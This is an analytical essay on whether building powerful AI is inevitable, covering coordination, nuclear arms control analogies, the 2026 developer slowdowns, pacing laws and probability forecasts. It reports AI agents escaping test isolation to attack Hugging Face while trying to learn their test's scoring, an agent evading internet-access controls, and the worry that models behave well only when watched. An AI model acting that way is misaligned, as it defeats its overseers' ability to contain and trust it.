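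There is some evidence that coordination has improved. Before the twentieth century no treaty covered almost every country, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A determinist would point out that manufacturers soon had substitutes for those chemicals, so the success fits the rule. The determinist's best reply, though, is that coordination has improved over generations, while AI has improved enormously within a few years. Kulveit himself describes a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless. Improving coordination is therefore a better argument against the completion conjecture, which has no deadline, than against a forecast for the next decade.

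Drago proposes changing what people build. Governments and companies supported solar and wind power when both were far too expensive, and both became cheap enough to compete with fossil fuels. The United States reached the Moon long before any market would have paid for the trip. Drago thinks people could likewise speed up AI that helps workers, so that it competes with AI that replaces them. He argues that harmful technologies make this easier because they create customers for something better.

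The determinist can accept nearly all of this. Subsidies made solar power cheap sooner, but it spread because it was cheap. Astronauts stopped landing on the Moon once the political reasons for going had faded. On this view, governments can speed up a technology's arrival, but it lasts only if people still have a reason to use it. And AI that replaces workers may still come later if it is more profitable than the alternatives.

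A technology that arrives later can have very different effects. *Water Above the Ocean* compares technology to the end of the British Empire, which it describes as inevitable. Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. This is a reason to care about how AI develops even if nobody can prevent it, but it doesn't make powerful AI less likely. Drago's alternative would count against the forecast only if it kept AI from outperforming people in fields like science, but he wants AI that is just as transformative.

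### Whether AI is harder to restrain than nuclear weapons

Dung considers the objection that international agreements have kept states from using nuclear weapons, but doesn't find it very reassuring. The United States used them in 1945, there have been several close calls since, and the number of nuclear states has grown despite treaties. He also gives reasons to think AI will be harder to restrain.

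Much like nuclear weapons, frontier AI currently takes a large project that only a few actors can afford and that others can monitor. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Iran built a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, but a data centre of that size would be much harder to hide. So for now, the scale of nuclear weapons projects doesn't show that AI is harder to restrain.

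Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant is recognisable early in its construction. The nuclear comparison also gets weaker over time, because better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of training a model of a given ability, while making weapons-grade uranium has remained a job for governments since 1945. A stolen model, unlike a stolen warhead, can also be copied. Chips matter a great deal for a forecast about 2030, but Dung's deadline is 2100, and for most of the time until then they may offer little protection unless governments also control who gets cheaper ones.

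Dung's second reason is that nuclear weapons don't contribute to economic growth, and few companies or individuals have a stake in them. AI's need for chips and large sites widens this difference, because chipmakers, power companies and construction firms now profit from AI as well. But large sites also give people who live nearby something physical to protest against, which an algorithm alone wouldn't. Opposition to nuclear power began with people who didn't want a particular plant near them and grew into national movements.

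He also argues that everyone agrees nuclear weapons are dangerous, while people disagree about AI. The scarcity of chips can't settle that disagreement, but an accident might, since AI Impacts finds that opponents of nuclear power and challenge trials still cite disasters from decades ago. But agreement about the danger isn't enough. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do, and the world's arsenals still kept growing until the 1980s, when they held more than 60,000 warheads.

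Governments could also tolerate some failure in controlling nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, and governments count it as a partial success that no more do. The same degree of control over powerful AI would leave several governments with it. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case even the controls on nuclear technology would be too weak a model.

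## Whether companies and governments can slow or stop development

For now, frontier AI depends on chips and sites that governments could control, so whether anyone holds it back depends largely on whether governments and developers want to. Their conduct in 2026 is the best evidence about premise 4, provided we distinguish three outcomes: a company delays a model by weeks, developers slow the whole field so that powerful AI arrives years later than it otherwise would, or people forgo powerful AI altogether. A company that delays a model by weeks hasn't shown that it would forgo powerful AI.

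### The record of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race models predict this behaviour from a developer that expects its rivals to carry on. But Anthropic also held back its most capable model, Mythos, from that February until June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, quotes Amodei's later estimate that holding it back probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

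Scientific American reported that in June Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse to slow down.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI thought it had isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes similar incidents at Anthropic, which had set up its tests badly. In August,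 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) borrowed a phrase from *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement from that summer, and called on developers to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

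Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Amodei said that pacing progress didn't mean halting training.

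Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for the plan, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump refused to slow down, because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's development.

Later that month an OpenAI agent got around the controls on its internet access during training. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. OpenAI nonetheless released GPT-6.2 by the end of November.

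On 25 September the United States announced a channel through which it and China would report AI incidents to each other, along with further talks. Four days later Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and neither agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had slowed down unilaterally. It had delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for its next generation of models from November to January. It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Constantin (2026) lists Anthropic's other measures in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company had paused the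 general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei also asked Congress to pass a law with five elements:

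- an assessment of the risks whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally
- mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, with the power to block a model
- evaluators inside each company
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successors
- capability thresholds that developers may not pass without matching improvements in safety and security

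In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman say they want capability thresholds and limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people. Those limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. But Altman and Brockman consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

### How much the developers slowed down

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes what Anthropic risked in competing with OpenAI and Google, but not how much time the world gained. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. Gaining one year would take about nine six-week delays, and every leading developer would have to take part.

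Google didn't join in. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) recounts that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, while Anthropic's training run was on hold, and Google says it ranks first on an index of coding agents. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's leap to self-improvement.

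If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it was a year ago, as METR found, then a year with a six-week delay still contains about 1.8 years of progress at the old rate. Even this calculation overstates the loss, because the delay affects only pretraining, and the company can keep improving existing models in the meantime. It released new versions of two of them on 9 November.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so outsiders can't check that the company moved it. But the post also notes that Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October. A company can face legal action over a false statement in a prospectus, so the delay was probably real. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

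OpenAI likewise says that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". Its revenue stalled soon afterwards, though this seems to have been mainly because of the weak reception of GPT-6.2.

The most extreme version of premise 4, that competition makes even a short delay impossible, is false, because two leading developers slowed down voluntarily while a strong rival didn't. Neither has yet kept this up long enough to show whether a company could do so for years.

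### Why Anthropic's shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to ABC News. The prospectus had already disclosed the delay, so the delay can't explain much of the rise. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors reward a company for slowing down, or that caution would cost developers very little.

Tech Trenches offers another explanation. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares, whatever their managers thought of the essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the news shortly before the market opened. The shares were up about 7% in the morning and, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*,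 about 10% by early afternoon. Part of the rise came hours after the news and nearer the close, which fits this explanation.

The share price also fluctuated too much to reveal a cost of this size. It had been below the offer price of $83 a week earlier. Six weeks of revenue at October's rate is about $9 billion, or about 0.6% of the company's value that morning, and the shares often move more than that in a day. Some investors may also have liked the proposed laws, because rules that slow every company make it harder to overtake a leader. The rise does suggest that investors didn't expect the delay to seriously harm Anthropic, but it is almost no evidence of how they would react to a two-year pause.

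### Whether stopping is infeasible or unwanted

In the same essay that announced the delay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. The second and third are about whether stopping is desirable. The first is a reason only for democracies not to stop alone, and doesn't show whether everyone could stop together.

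In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and suspects that he wouldn't. Without an answer, Amodei's statement is better evidence of what Anthropic intends than of what is possible. It is strong evidence of Anthropic's intentions because he made it while arguing for a slowdown.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Both promises are conditional, and each company would judge for itself whether its condition had been met. Zvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong about safety. OpenAI's promise covers only superintelligence, so the company could keep it and still build powerful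 AI.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the clearest attempt to make people forgo any kind of AI. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. After the pause, developers could build AI that outperformed people at hacking or engineering, as long as it didn't meet the bill's definition of superintelligence.

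Premise 4 is about people who want to stop AI development, but in 2026 hardly any of them were in a position to try. Amodei and Altman could have halted their own companies but chose to pace them instead. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, could restrict chips and data centres, but neither seems to want to slow his own country down. Sanders and Casar want a ban but don't have the votes. The year was therefore a weak test of the premise, but it did show that the people with the most power to stop AI mostly want somebody to build it. That supports the forecast more directly than premise 4 does.

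### What could hold a slowdown in place

A company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, so pacing over years would need something to keep developers to it.

Licensing would require developers to get permission before training or deploying a frontier model. Amodei's second proposal comes close to this. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object, in an essay that Common Dreams quotes, that scientists and regulators don't know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. If they are right, the effect of licensing depends on who has the burden of proof. If regulators must prove that a model is dangerous before they can refuse a licence, every developer will get one, and the law could delay development by only weeks. But if developers must prove that their models are safe, the law will work as a ban until they can, and the country could forgo powerful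 AI.

OpenAI proposes defining capability thresholds by perplexity, alongside other evaluations, because it considers perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. But nobody can tell from perplexity what a model will be able to do, which is the same problem *If Anyone Builds It* raised about forecasts. Developers can also make a model much better at long tasks, by rewarding its successes or giving it better software tools, without improving its predictions of text. A threshold based on perplexity alone would miss that progress. For the first threshold, OpenAI would require developers to show above all that people can still monitor what the model is doing, which developers can test now.

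The waiting period has a narrower target, AI that speeds up AI research. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. If work on each generation of models can begin only once the previous generation is allowed to help, the number of generations a year depends on how long the work and the wait take.

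| Time needed to build each generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 a year | 2.7 a year | 1.7 a year |
| 30 days | 12.2 a year | 8.3 a year | 3.0 a year |
| 7 days | 52.1 a year | 17.4 a year | 3.8 a year |

A 14-day wait barely matters while a generation takes four months. If automation cut that to one month, developers would still produce nearly three times as many generations a year as before. With a 90-day wait, the same automation would only bring them back to three a year, and further automation could not take them much past four. Anthropic has therefore adopted a version of the wait that does little of what Amodei wants the law to do. Reuters attributes the difference to investor pressure.

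Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks even the longer wait would let progress accelerate dramatically. He could be right, because the table shows the number of generations but not how much each one improves on the last. Older models can also keep helping during the wait.

Governments could control chips more easily than anything else. Amodei wants the United States to maintain its export controls and supports three bills to tighten control over chips. These measures would slow China. To slow everyone, governments could cap the computing power used in any training run, as Aguirre proposes, but a fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, a model that needs ten times the permitted computation today would fit under the cap in just over two years. A fixed cap would therefore slow development, but governments would have to keep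 lowering it to stop powerful AI from being built.

An agreement between states would also need verification. The American channel with China covers incidents, and relies on each side to report its own incidents willingly. The biological weapons treaty also relied on trust, and the Soviet Union broke it. Evaluators inside companies are the closest thing to inspectors so far, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. But Zvi notes that developers haven't given evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Chinese inspectors are unlikely to get more access than an American nonprofit that the company invited in.

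Liability gives companies a financial reason to avoid harm, without requiring them to get permission to build. Amodei opposes any weakening of the existing rules, under which companies pay for harm if they failed to take reasonable care. He also says that obeying an AI safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Aguirre proposes a much stricter rule, under which developers would pay even if they had been careful. Under Amodei's version, a company that took every reasonable precaution with a very dangerous system would owe nothing if the system caused harm. The threat of lawsuits would therefore make developers more careful but would seldom make them give up a system.

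All of these laws depend on public support. In a poll of American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns on the subject, but this November's votes to restrict data centres also suggest public support for limits, and Lotz reports that calls for new limits are growing as power shifts in Washington. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override a president's veto, so until then a national law he opposes would need support from many members of his own party.

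### Grace's case for trying

Grace argued in her 2022 essay that people give up on slowing AI because they imagine it would take something like a world government. Coordination is usually just people learning what others want, following norms, or declining to be the first to do something reckless. She also pointed out that obstructing a technology doesn't take much discernment, since regulators have slowed medicine and nuclear power without always understanding which risks were serious. Because a slowdown can be partial, many small obstacles can add up to a useful delay even if none is decisive.

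The events of 2026 support part of this. Anthropic's delay required only a decision by the company's leaders, without a treaty or a law. Within days of Amodei's first essay, three of his main competitors had endorsed it, which few people would have predicted a year before. But a company can endorse a slowdown without slowing down, and of the three only Altman is known to have slowed his company's work, mainly because its own agents had misbehaved. Grace's case is strongest for delays of months. Small obstacles could add up to years of delay if most countries kept imposing them, but they wouldn't stop a determined government.

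She is also right that pessimism can be partly self-fulfilling. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic explains that it builds a technology it considers dangerous because "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers at the frontier who care about safety. Here Anthropic assumes premise 4. Each company that acts on this argument gives the others more reason to believe that powerful AI is coming regardless, and Zvi complains that Anthropic's attempt to set a good example also draws its rivals into racing.

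### Whether warning signs are enough

Dung's doubt about warnings has two parts. A warning might never come, or it might come and change too little.

Some warnings have now come. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved long before they could do serious damage, and Amodei stresses that nobody was hurt. This weakens the first doubt, at least for systems of this kind. But people only learn from the failures they can see. If developers train their models until the visible misbehaviour stops, the models may behave well all the time or only when someone is watching. Models that behave well only when watched would look just as safe in tests, so the incidents of 2026 can't show that the most dangerous systems will also give visible warning.

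The warnings changed what developers do. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known how to use the time. He writes that studying the dangers of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and names the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. OpenAI paused training twice after its agents escaped its controls.

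Those responses fall well short of what Dung's argument requires. The companies' pauses lasted weeks, and the governments set up a hotline and signed a voluntary accord. If Amodei's estimate from September is right, a swarm could be capable of causing a disaster between March and September 2027, and a new Congress will have had only a few months to act by then. In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. So far, warning signs have led to short delays and a serious debate about pacing, but they have persuaded almost nobody in power to forgo powerful AI. A worse accident might persuade more of them, but Dung worries that a much worse one could come too late.

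### Rules that suit the leaders

Some critics suspect that the leading developers want regulation because it would protect them. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the rules to serve its own interests. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that the fears of Anthropic's leaders were sincere. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a similar charge after Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that only companies with large legal teams could cope with the proposed rules, which would let those companies keep out new competitors.

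This argument is economically sound. If complying with the law cost $100 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.1% of its current revenue, while a company with $100 million in revenue would pay all of it. But a company that small can't afford to train frontier models, so the law would mainly protect the leaders from well-funded rivals just behind them. The waiting period would have the opposite effect, because it would delay developers whose new models advance the frontier, while those further back could continue at full speed and catch up.

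Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but makes a different accusation, which matters more for premise 4. He says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an October draft that the industry wrote. It would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. On his account, Anthropic publicly asks for strict rules while privately working for weak ones. Westover and Sheffield fear that even Amodei's stricter proposals would let companies carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

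Amodei has promised to make a strong law one of his top priorities, and now says that federal rules should be a minimum that states may exceed. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills. To test this, he proposes that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it. The new Congress convenes in January, when Anthropic also plans to start training its next model.

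## How probable the conclusion is

Estimating how likely people are to build powerful AI requires putting numbers on phrases such as "strong incentive." Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the period up to 2070. He gave a 65% chance that it would become possible and affordable to build powerful systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation, and an 80% chance that, if it did, there would be strong incentives to build them. The chance of both is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%.

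Carlsmith's 80% is the chance that the incentive will be strong, not the chance that people will act on it. The remaining 20% comes mainly from the possibility that systems that don't plan will do most tasks well enough, and he doesn't mention refusal to build there.

A forecast that people will build such systems needs two more numbers. One is the chance that they build them when the incentive is strong. The other is the chance that they build them anyway when it is weak, since Carlsmith notes that somebody might do it out of scientific curiosity. If we guess 90% and 30%, the result is

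0.65 × (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 51%

Powerful AI as defined here doesn't have to plan, so the doubt about planners doesn't apply. Carlsmith's 65% and the guessed 90% then give 59%, or somewhat more, because powerful AI of any kind is at least as feasible as the kind that plans. That is still far from "nearly certain". To reach 95% in two steps, a forecaster would need about 97.5% for each. Carlsmith wrote before ChatGPT existed and has since said that his estimates have shifted. He also expected higher numbers for later dates.

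### Ten steps to less than 1%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, reaches a very different estimate by multiplying ten probabilities. Each is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to replace a person | 16% |
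| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The first five multiply to about 1.1%, the last five to about 38%, and all ten to 0.4%.

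Much of this pessimism comes from the definition, which requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and to be in large-scale use by 2043. But powerful AI needs no robots and could be very expensive. If we drop the steps for cost, robots and mass production and keep the other numbers, the chance rises from 0.4% to about 9%.

Small errors also compound when a forecast multiplies many probabilities. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten steps at 80% give 11%, so a forecaster who is a little too cautious at every step ends up with an estimate that is far too low.

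The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. Each step then looks 60% likely, and multiplying the five together gives 8%. But the true chance that all five succeed is about 30%, because that chance is 59% if AI is easy to build and close to zero if it is hard. A careful forecaster would give the first step 60%, the second 75% if the first succeeds, and the third 84% if the first two succeed, since each success makes the easy case more likely.

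Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low result, but say they adjusted each step for the success of the earlier ones. For example, they expect that in a world on its way to AGI, chip factories would be built much faster, and war and regulation would be more likely. Their probabilities don't rise from step to step as in the earlier example, but that isn't a mistake if the later steps are harder. Carlsmith adds that an argument with very few steps can hide how many things have to go right.

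Developments since 2023 affect their capability steps more than their method. Time horizons have grown from minutes to about a working week, so 60% for the algorithms looks low. The learning step is less settled. In April, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still listed continuous learning from experience as an unsolved problem, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

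The 16% for cost rested on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that chips were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years, which leaves a thousandfold gap unless AI needs much less computation than a brain does. For some work it evidently does, because on small budgets the best agents in METR's training contest achieved more per dollar than experts. As for chips and power, four companies planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings this year. Anyone repeating the exercise today would have to raise several of the probabilities, though this evidence doesn't make AI that meets their full definition likely by 2043.

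### What forecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It defined AGI as AI on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Respondents estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert said 80%. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

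People often quote the year 2050 without its condition. Multiplying by the 80% probability that the condition holds gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

The forecasts also vary widely around the median. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. So even someone who knew which expert to trust would be left with a wide range.

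The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The first forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the second presumably does too.

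They had published longer estimates less than three months earlier. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their earlier models had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. It was honest of them to update so much, but the size of the update also shows how unstable such forecasts are. They wrote the post quickly and warn that it may contain errors.

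Forecasts for AGI are even earlier when the definition is looser. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. About 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The survey is small, but it suggests that two people can agree about what AI can do and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

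Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the institute's survey, for example, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

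This is a good reason to shift the panel's dates earlier, but not to adopt the AI Futures dates outright. The evidence covers only eighteen months of unusually fast progress, and forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks may still be right about how long AI will take to match professionals in every occupation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates and that none seemed especially reliable.

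### Feasibility or choice

Most of the disagreement about when powerful AI will be built concerns feasibility. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table, removing every kind of derailment would raise the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 only from 0.4% to 1.1%. Treating the five technical steps as certain instead would raise it to 38%.

The gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project is similar. The middle of the project's range is a 50% chance of AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028. The panel's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039 of a milestone that is, if anything, less demanding. Someone who accepted both the project's view of the technology and the panel's 20% would have to be at least 60% sure that a deliberate slowdown would begin within about a year and last more than a decade. Nothing governments did in 2026 makes such a long slowdown that likely, so the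 two groups must mainly disagree about how fast AI can improve.

The closer powerful AI is to being feasible, the more the forecast depends on what people choose to do. If all the technical steps in the table came true, regulation and warnings from AI would account for about as much of the remaining doubt as war, pandemics and depressions. A forecaster who thinks powerful AI will be feasible next year is uncertain mainly about how people will act.

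### What the deadline does

Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, objects that "inevitable" has no time limit and that almost anything will happen eventually. He suggests saying "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. The claim that superintelligence is 10-inevitable can turn out false.

Suppose powerful AI is already feasible, and each year people have a 95% chance of preventing it from being built. The chance that they prevent it for ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and for fifty years it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The probability that powerful AI is built is therefore about 40% within ten years and 92% within fifty, even if people's behavior doesn't change.

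The fifty-year figure depends on the risk staying the same. The risk could fall, because inspectors, licences and treaties may be easier to maintain than to set up. Carlsmith also expects that frightening failures could lead to worldwide bans that would otherwise seem out of the question. The risk could also rise, because better algorithms and cheaper chips let more people build the system.

| Yearly risk that restraint fails | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 25 years | Lasts 50 years |
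|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 60% | 28% | 8% |
| Starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year | 72% | 62% | 60% |
| Starts at 5% and rises by a tenth each year | 43% | under 1% | under 1% |

In the second row, restraint has about a 60% chance of lasting forever, because the yearly risks of it ending shrink so fast that their sum is finite. An event that has some risk of happening every year is therefore certain to happen eventually only if that risk doesn't fall too quickly.

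Uncertainty about the yearly risk that restraint ends has a similar effect. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but restraint has a 31% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 8% if the risk is known to be 5%. Nearly all of that 31% comes from the case where the risk is 1%.

These figures also assume that restraint has begun, which the record of 2026 gives little reason to take for granted. Suppose there is only a 30% chance that anyone is holding powerful AI back when it becomes feasible, and that otherwise somebody builds it soon. The chance that it is built within fifty years of becoming feasible is then 98% if the yearly risk that restraint fails stays at 5%, and 82% if that risk falls by a tenth each year. So "nearly certain" can be a reasonable estimate for a distant deadline if the forecaster is confident of feasibility and expects restraint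 either not to start or not to get easier. With the same assumptions about people, it is reasonable for 2030 only if the forecaster is also very sure that the technology will be feasible by then.

### Whether believing it helps to make it true

The 30% in that example depends partly on what people expect, because someone who considers restraint hopeless is unlikely to attempt it. According to Borretti, this belief leads executives to conclude that they must build superintelligence first, security officials to conclude that they must beat China, and safety researchers to look for ways to make superintelligence go well instead of ways to stop it. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

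Borretti argues that the belief is also mistaken, because there are in effect only two frontier companies, both in the same city, and each advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. That count is too low, given Google's recent models and the Chinese developers who are only months behind. But governments could still find and regulate all of these companies, so his broader point holds.

In the earlier game with two developers, what each expects the other to do makes no difference when the danger of catastrophe is 10%. When the danger is 30%, pacing is the better choice only if a developer thinks the rival is more than 54% likely to pace. With the same technology and payoffs, two developers who each put that likelihood at 60% would both pace, and two who each put it at 50% would both race. So developers' expectations about each other can determine whether they race, but only if they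 already think the danger is serious.

People can expect powerful AI soon and still think it can be stopped. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher next year and want an industry-wide pause for that reason. Such a forecast can prompt action that makes it less likely to come true. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

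Borretti's essay and Fisher and Severini's conceptual study don't test whether believing that AI is inevitable changes what anyone does. The belief and the spending could easily occur together because both respond to the same progress and profits. An executive might also justify a decision made for money by saying that AI is inevitable.

Several findings would suggest that believing powerful AI is unavoidable and near has no effect on whether companies build it. One would be that companies whose leaders don't believe this spend as much on frontier training as believers with similar revenue and rivals. Another would be that changes in belief always follow changes in spending. A third would be that a developer with reliable proof that its rivals had stopped carried on at the same speed. The third would be the most convincing, because the developer would no longer expect its rivals to build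 powerful AI but would still have the commercial incentive to build it.

Nobody has yet run anything like that test. Google kept releasing models while Anthropic delayed a training run, but a six-week delay gave Google little reason to think its rivals were stopping. The belief probably isn't needed to explain most of the investment, since the large data-centre companies could justify their present spending without it. It may still explain why people who fear powerful AI, such as the founders of Anthropic, decided to build AI themselves.
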